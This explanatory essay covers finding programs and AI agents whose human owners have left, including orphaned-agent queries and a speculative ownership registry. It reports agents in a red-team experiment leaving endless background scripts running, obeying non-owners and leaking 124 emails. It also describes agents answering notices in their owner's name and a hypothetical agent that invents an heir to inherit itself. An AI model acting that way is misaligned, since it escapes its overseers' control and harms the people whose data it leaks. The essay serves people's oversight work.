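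The administrator sends a notice to the engineer's former manager, the finance department's shared mailbox and the team that runs the sales database. The manager replies that the pipeline belongs to finance, which is a useful lead, but nobody in finance has accepted responsibility. The database team confirms that the pipeline reads two tables each quarter, which shows that it works but not that anyone wants it. Finance doesn't reply, but the only person who reads the mailbox is on leave, so the silence doesn't show whether finance still needs the pipeline. A second notice in June also gets no answer.

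The data engineering team offers to maintain the pipeline if someone can explain what it is for. Until someone does, the pipeline has no operator.

**Restriction.** In June, the administrator removes the pipeline's permission to change the sales database, which it hasn't used in the past year. No problems appear for the rest of the month, but the pipeline doesn't run during that time. The July run finishes normally, so it evidently didn't need the permission. The folder's log shows that only the company's tax-filing software opened the new file. That software imports everything in the folder automatically, so the administrator still doesn't know whether a person uses the figures.

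The administrator waits until 1 October to pause the pipeline, because a two-week pause in August, when no run is due, would be useless. They then save the pipeline's state, test the copy on a spare machine and disable the schedule. They leave a note in the shared folder explaining why the new file is missing and whom to call. They wait for complaints until 15 October, which leaves about two weeks before the return is due.

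On 8 October, a tax accountant calls to ask where the figures are. The call shows that somebody wants the output, but the pipeline still needs an operator because the accountant can't repair or change it. The administrator switches the schedule back on, starts the missed run by hand and checks the result against the July file. The accountant has the figures that afternoon. The data engineering team takes over the pipeline, and the administrator sends its failure alerts to the whole team and records that it is meant to run quarterly. That record expires in a year unless the team renews it.

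**Deletion.** The administrator deletes only the former engineer's old account, after checking that nothing else uses it. If nobody had called by 15 October, the administrator would have run the pipeline and taken the file to the head of the tax team, because waiting longer could have made the company miss its deadline. If the head of tax hadn't needed the file either, the administrator could have left the pipeline off, but would have kept the saved copy for at least another year and any tax records for as long as the law requires.

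## What changes when the unattended program is an AI agent

In the tax pipeline example, the accountant's phone call was good evidence because the pipeline couldn't have made it. Code changes, replies and repairs have counted as signs of an operator for the same reason, but an AI agent can produce all of them by itself. Agents now run on the same kinds of schedules as cron jobs.

### Agents that run on a schedule

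Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes scheduled tasks that combine a saved prompt with access to code repositories and other services. A task can start hourly, nightly or weekly, or whenever another program calls it. It runs on Anthropic's servers, so it continues when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a task that picks the top bug from a list at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, a proposed code change that waits for somebody to accept it.

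OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, these jobs "run unattended" and don't stop to ask for approval unless the customer's organisation requires it.

Some scheduled agents depend on the user's computer. Codex jobs tied to a project need the app to be running, and the local version of Anthropic's scheduled tasks needs the app open and the computer awake. A local agent will therefore usually stop soon after an employee leaves and hands in the laptop, but a cloud agent may keep running.

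So unattended running is a standard feature of both products, but the published usage figures don't show how common it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out scheduled runs.

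The same study looked at 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The most autonomous uses included regular system health checks and cryptocurrency trading, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The other 27% didn't necessarily come from unattended agents, because a person may have reviewed the work later. The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so one busy agent can appear thousands of times. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, so even the model's supplier can't easily tell how long an agent has gone without human input.

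People are delegating more, according to OpenAI's data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. It also found that the share of individual users who requested a task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The agent may finish such a task much sooner.

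### Signs that an agent can produce by itself

According to Anthropic, anything a Claude scheduled task does through a user's linked accounts, including code commits and messages to colleagues, appears under that user's name. If an engineer sets up a weekly task to update documentation, then moves to another department and forgets about it, a detector that counts commits as visits will record the engineer as a weekly visitor for as long as the task runs. The problem is growing, as coding agents now work on more than twice the share of GitHub projects that they did in late 2025, according to Anthropic.

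By default, Claude puts its changes on branches (separate lines of work in a repository) whose names begin with "claude/". A detector can ignore these branches, but a user can tell the agent to use a different one.

**Varied behaviour** is also an unreliable sign of a person. A cron job issues the same command every time, while an agent chooses its steps on each run and may write something different. Its timing can look human too. An agent that reviews every new pull request will be busiest during office hours, because that is when people open them. IBM's iCSI system used daytime logins and signs of manual maintenance to recognise some of the machines in use, and an agent with access to a machine could produce both.

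**Repairs** are weaker evidence of an operator when an agent can make them. In the earlier example of 10,000 scheduled jobs, 90% of failures without an operator went unrepaired for a month, compared with 9% of those with one, so a repair was about nine times as likely if the job had an operator. Suppose an agent now fixes 80% of failures by itself, whether or not the operator is still there, and people handle the rest as before. Repairs would then follow 82% of failures without an operator and 98% of those with one, so a repair would be very weak evidence of an operator. An unrepaired failure would still be ten times as likely without an operator, but there would be only a fifth as many.

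The failures that remain could be especially informative, because some need a person to fix them. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped work by itself in interactive sessions, it did so to request missing credentials or access 12% of the time. If a scheduled agent has been waiting a month for a password, probably nobody is reading its requests.

A failure may also be harder to see. In Anthropic's system, a run counts as successful if the session ends without a reported failure, even if the agent couldn't do the work. Blocked network requests and missing tools appear only in the full transcript, so an agent could fail every night while its history shows only successful runs.

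**A new scheduled job** doesn't show that a person created it. Codex can create and change its own scheduled jobs when a user asks or when a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for the agent, calls for it. In OpenAI's example, a skill monitors a pull request by setting up a recurring job that fixes problems reviewers raise. The user may have asked only for help with the pull request and never seen the schedule.

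Anyone sending a notice to a program's owner can't assume that a reply came from the owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 with agents that had their own email accounts. The agents answered routine messages and referred unusual ones to their owners. A notice asking whether a program is still needed could easily look routine, and an agent that manages its owner's mailbox could answer it without the owner knowing.

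An agent's conversation with a person also doesn't show that its operator is present. The agents in the experiment obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. An agent could keep serving such people long after its operator had left.

According to Anthropic, a scheduled task's saved prompt can't count as approval for anything the agent does during the run, because the prompt shows only that an authorised session stored it earlier. An administrator can treat automatic replies such as "We still need this" the same way, as evidence only of what somebody wanted on the day they wrote the instruction.

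**Payment** was already weak evidence, and some agents don't need an operator's card. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. Most company agents are less independent. Claude's scheduled tasks stop while the user's subscription is paused, and the user has to turn them back on afterwards. They also turn off after 72 hours without a working GitHub connection. A task that resumed after either stop probably had an operator at that point.

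An active employment record keeps more of its value as evidence because an agent can't normally add itself to the payroll. However, someone who still works there may have forgotten the agent.

The table separates what documentation or observation supports from what is still an argument.

| Sign | Basis for thinking an agent can produce it | Better evidence of an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and messages in a person's name | Documented by Anthropic | A person's decision to accept or reject the agent's proposed changes |
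| Repairs | Documented by Anthropic; the effect on detectors is an argument | A new password or permission that only a person could grant |
| New scheduled jobs | Documented by OpenAI and observed by Shapira and colleagues | Somebody's explanation of what the job is for |
| Replies to email | Observed by Shapira and colleagues; a false reply to an abandonment notice is an argument | A conversation with the named owner |
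| Payment from its own earnings | Reported by Hu and Fangting for Spore.fun | A person's decision to renew |
| Human-looking timing | An argument from how event triggers work | None from timing alone |

### Jobs that outlast the request

Agents can also leave new unattended programs behind. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on virtual machines and used OpenClaw, an open-source system that connects a language model to tools, messaging and scheduling.

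One test began with an owner's mistake. A user was stepping in every few messages to keep two agents talking, but the owner thought the agents were replying to each other endlessly on their own, panicked, and shut one down. Even somebody watching can find it hard to tell a conversation that depends on a person from one that is running by itself.

The researchers then tried to create endless activity on purpose. In the first attempt, a user who wasn't the owner asked an agent named Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped, as it should have.

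In the second case, the user asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running.

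In the third attempt, Ash compared notes with another agent, Flux, which ended the conversation after about six minutes. In the fourth, the user told the two agents to keep answering each other, and they did so for about an hour before stopping the scheduled jobs that relayed their messages. Flux had also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely, but it isn't clear whether they stopped it.

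Agents left background processes running after finishing a request. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because its aim was to find weaknesses rather than measure rates. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice. The agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless an owner told them to, and usually asked for instructions instead of acting alone.

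The agents' owners were still there, so these leftovers weren't abandoned. But the person who asked for the scripts didn't own the machine, and the owner might not have known the scripts existed. If the owner later left, an administrator could find a running script with no record of who had asked for it.

Stopping a suspected agent may not stop the scripts it started, so the administrator should first list every process and schedule it has created. It would be better still to record the original request with each job and give the job an expiry date. Anthropic's one-time scheduled tasks already turn themselves off after they run.

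### Finding agents whose owners have left

Because agents can produce so much of the other evidence, it makes sense to check who is supposed to own them. Microsoft (2026) lists orphaned agents among ten common risks and defines them as agents whose owners have left the organisation or have deactivated accounts. It provides a database query for finding them, "Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners". The catalogue entry *AI Agents* traces this query to Microsoft's public code repository.

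The version in davidgodwinpratt-com.pages.dev's *AI Agents* covers agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them. It works in three steps:

1. It lists the sign-in names of all enabled accounts in the company directory.
2. It takes the latest record for each agent and removes deleted agents.
3. It flags each agent whose recorded owner isn't on the list of enabled accounts.

The query doesn't check activity, so it doesn't classify an agent as ownerless just because it is inactive. Microsoft has separate queries for agents that nobody has used for 30 days, which would flag a quarterly agent for about two-thirds of the year.

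If an employee changes surname and gets a new sign-in name, an agent that still lists the old name can be wrongly flagged as ownerless. *A365 AI Agents*, from davidgodwinpratt-com.pages.dev, describes a second version for agents managed through Microsoft's Agent 365 system. It avoids this problem by comparing permanent account identifiers instead of names.

That version has a different weakness. It checks only the first listed owner, so if a team of three runs an agent and the first person on the list leaves, it flags the agent even though the other two are still there. *Orphaned Security Agent Detection*, a query that Microsoft didn't write, is stricter and flags an agent if any listed owner is missing from the directory.

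Suppose an agent has three owners, each with an independent 15% chance of leaving the company within a year. The company removes people's accounts from the directory when they leave.

| Rule | Chance of a flag after one year | Share of flagged agents that still have a listed owner |
|---|---|---|
| First owner has left | 15% | About 98% |
| Any owner has left | 39% | About 99% |
| All owners have left | 0.3% | None |

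The last rule is the best of the three for team-run agents. It can still be wrong when a team takes over an agent without updating the register, which becomes more likely as the agent gets older. It can also be wrong when a company disables the account of somebody who is coming back, for example after long leave.

The site that copied the queries suggests exceptions to reduce wrong flags, but some would do more harm than good. One suggested filter is meant for cases where an administrator disabled the owner's account during a security audit. It excludes every agent whose owner's account is disabled, which would hide many of the agents the query is supposed to find.

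The queries also miss cases. The Agent 365 version skips agents with no recorded owner, much as Google's recommender seems to skip busy projects with no person listed. According to its documentation, Microsoft has since replaced the table that both versions read, so its current queries may fix some of these faults.

But no version of the query can detect that an owner has forgotten the agent, because the owner passes the test until the company closes their account.

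Automatic reassignment can make this worse. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* announced that administrators can assign ownerless agents to managers in bulk. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (2026) describes a rule that gives each agent to its previous owner's manager after an administrator reviews the list. The rule covers only agents made with one of Microsoft's tools and works only if the directory lists a manager.

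Suppose a manager has 40 staff, 15% of whom leave each year, and each leaver has five agents. If those agents were reassigned to the manager, that would add 30 a year. The query would no longer flag them, but the manager might not know what any of them does. Reassignment is still useful because it gives the administrator somebody to ask. It should count only as notifying the manager, and the register should show the agent as unclaimed until the manager accepts it.

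When an agent turns out to be orphaned or unused, Microsoft advises limiting its availability or quarantining it while administrators assess the risk, then reassigning or deleting it. Restricting an agent before giving notice is sensible if it has dangerous permissions, but otherwise a notice should still come first.

### Owners who die

A company can check whether a program's owner still works there, but nobody can do this for the agents that Hu and Fangting imagine. These agents run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain and no single party can easily change or shut down. An agent stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone can restart it by sending it money, even decades later, so long inactivity doesn't show that it has stopped permanently.

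It doesn't show what has happened to the owner either. On a blockchain, ownership means holding a secret key, and the key looks the same whether its holder is dead or asleep. A living owner who loses the key also loses control of the agent. Server logs have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The paper is speculative design, meaning it explores a problem by inventing a detailed future. It centres on a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common body.

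Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal, using language models to help play both sides. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agent. Someone could also hide a real death so that an ownerless agent still appeared to have an owner. To guard against false declarations, they would require several independent witnesses, delay the transfer, and let the supposedly dead owner cancel it during a challenge period by proving they are alive.

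The challenge period serves the same purpose as a notice before a shutdown, and it depends just as much on the owner seeing it. The paper doesn't specify how long the period should be. If an owner checks the agent about once a month at random times and gets no other warning, the chance that they will check within 14 days is only about 37%. Raising that to 95% would take a period of about three months. The length of the challenge period should therefore depend on how often the owner normally checks, and the warning should also go to the owner directly.

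In the paper's last attack, an agent pays people to pass identity checks for it, invents a human heir and inherits itself through that heir. The official record then lists a verified owner who doesn't exist. This attack is hypothetical, and the paper gives no example of an agent that has done it or even of one that has outlived its owner. Spore.fun is real, but it shows only that agents can hold money and pay some of their own costs.

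The fictional registry is weak because it accepts credentials as proof that a person is present. In the story, the false owner's paperwork is perfect, but nobody can arrange a meeting with that owner. A company that doubts whether an agent's listed owner is in charge can ask that person to come to a meeting and explain what the agent does.
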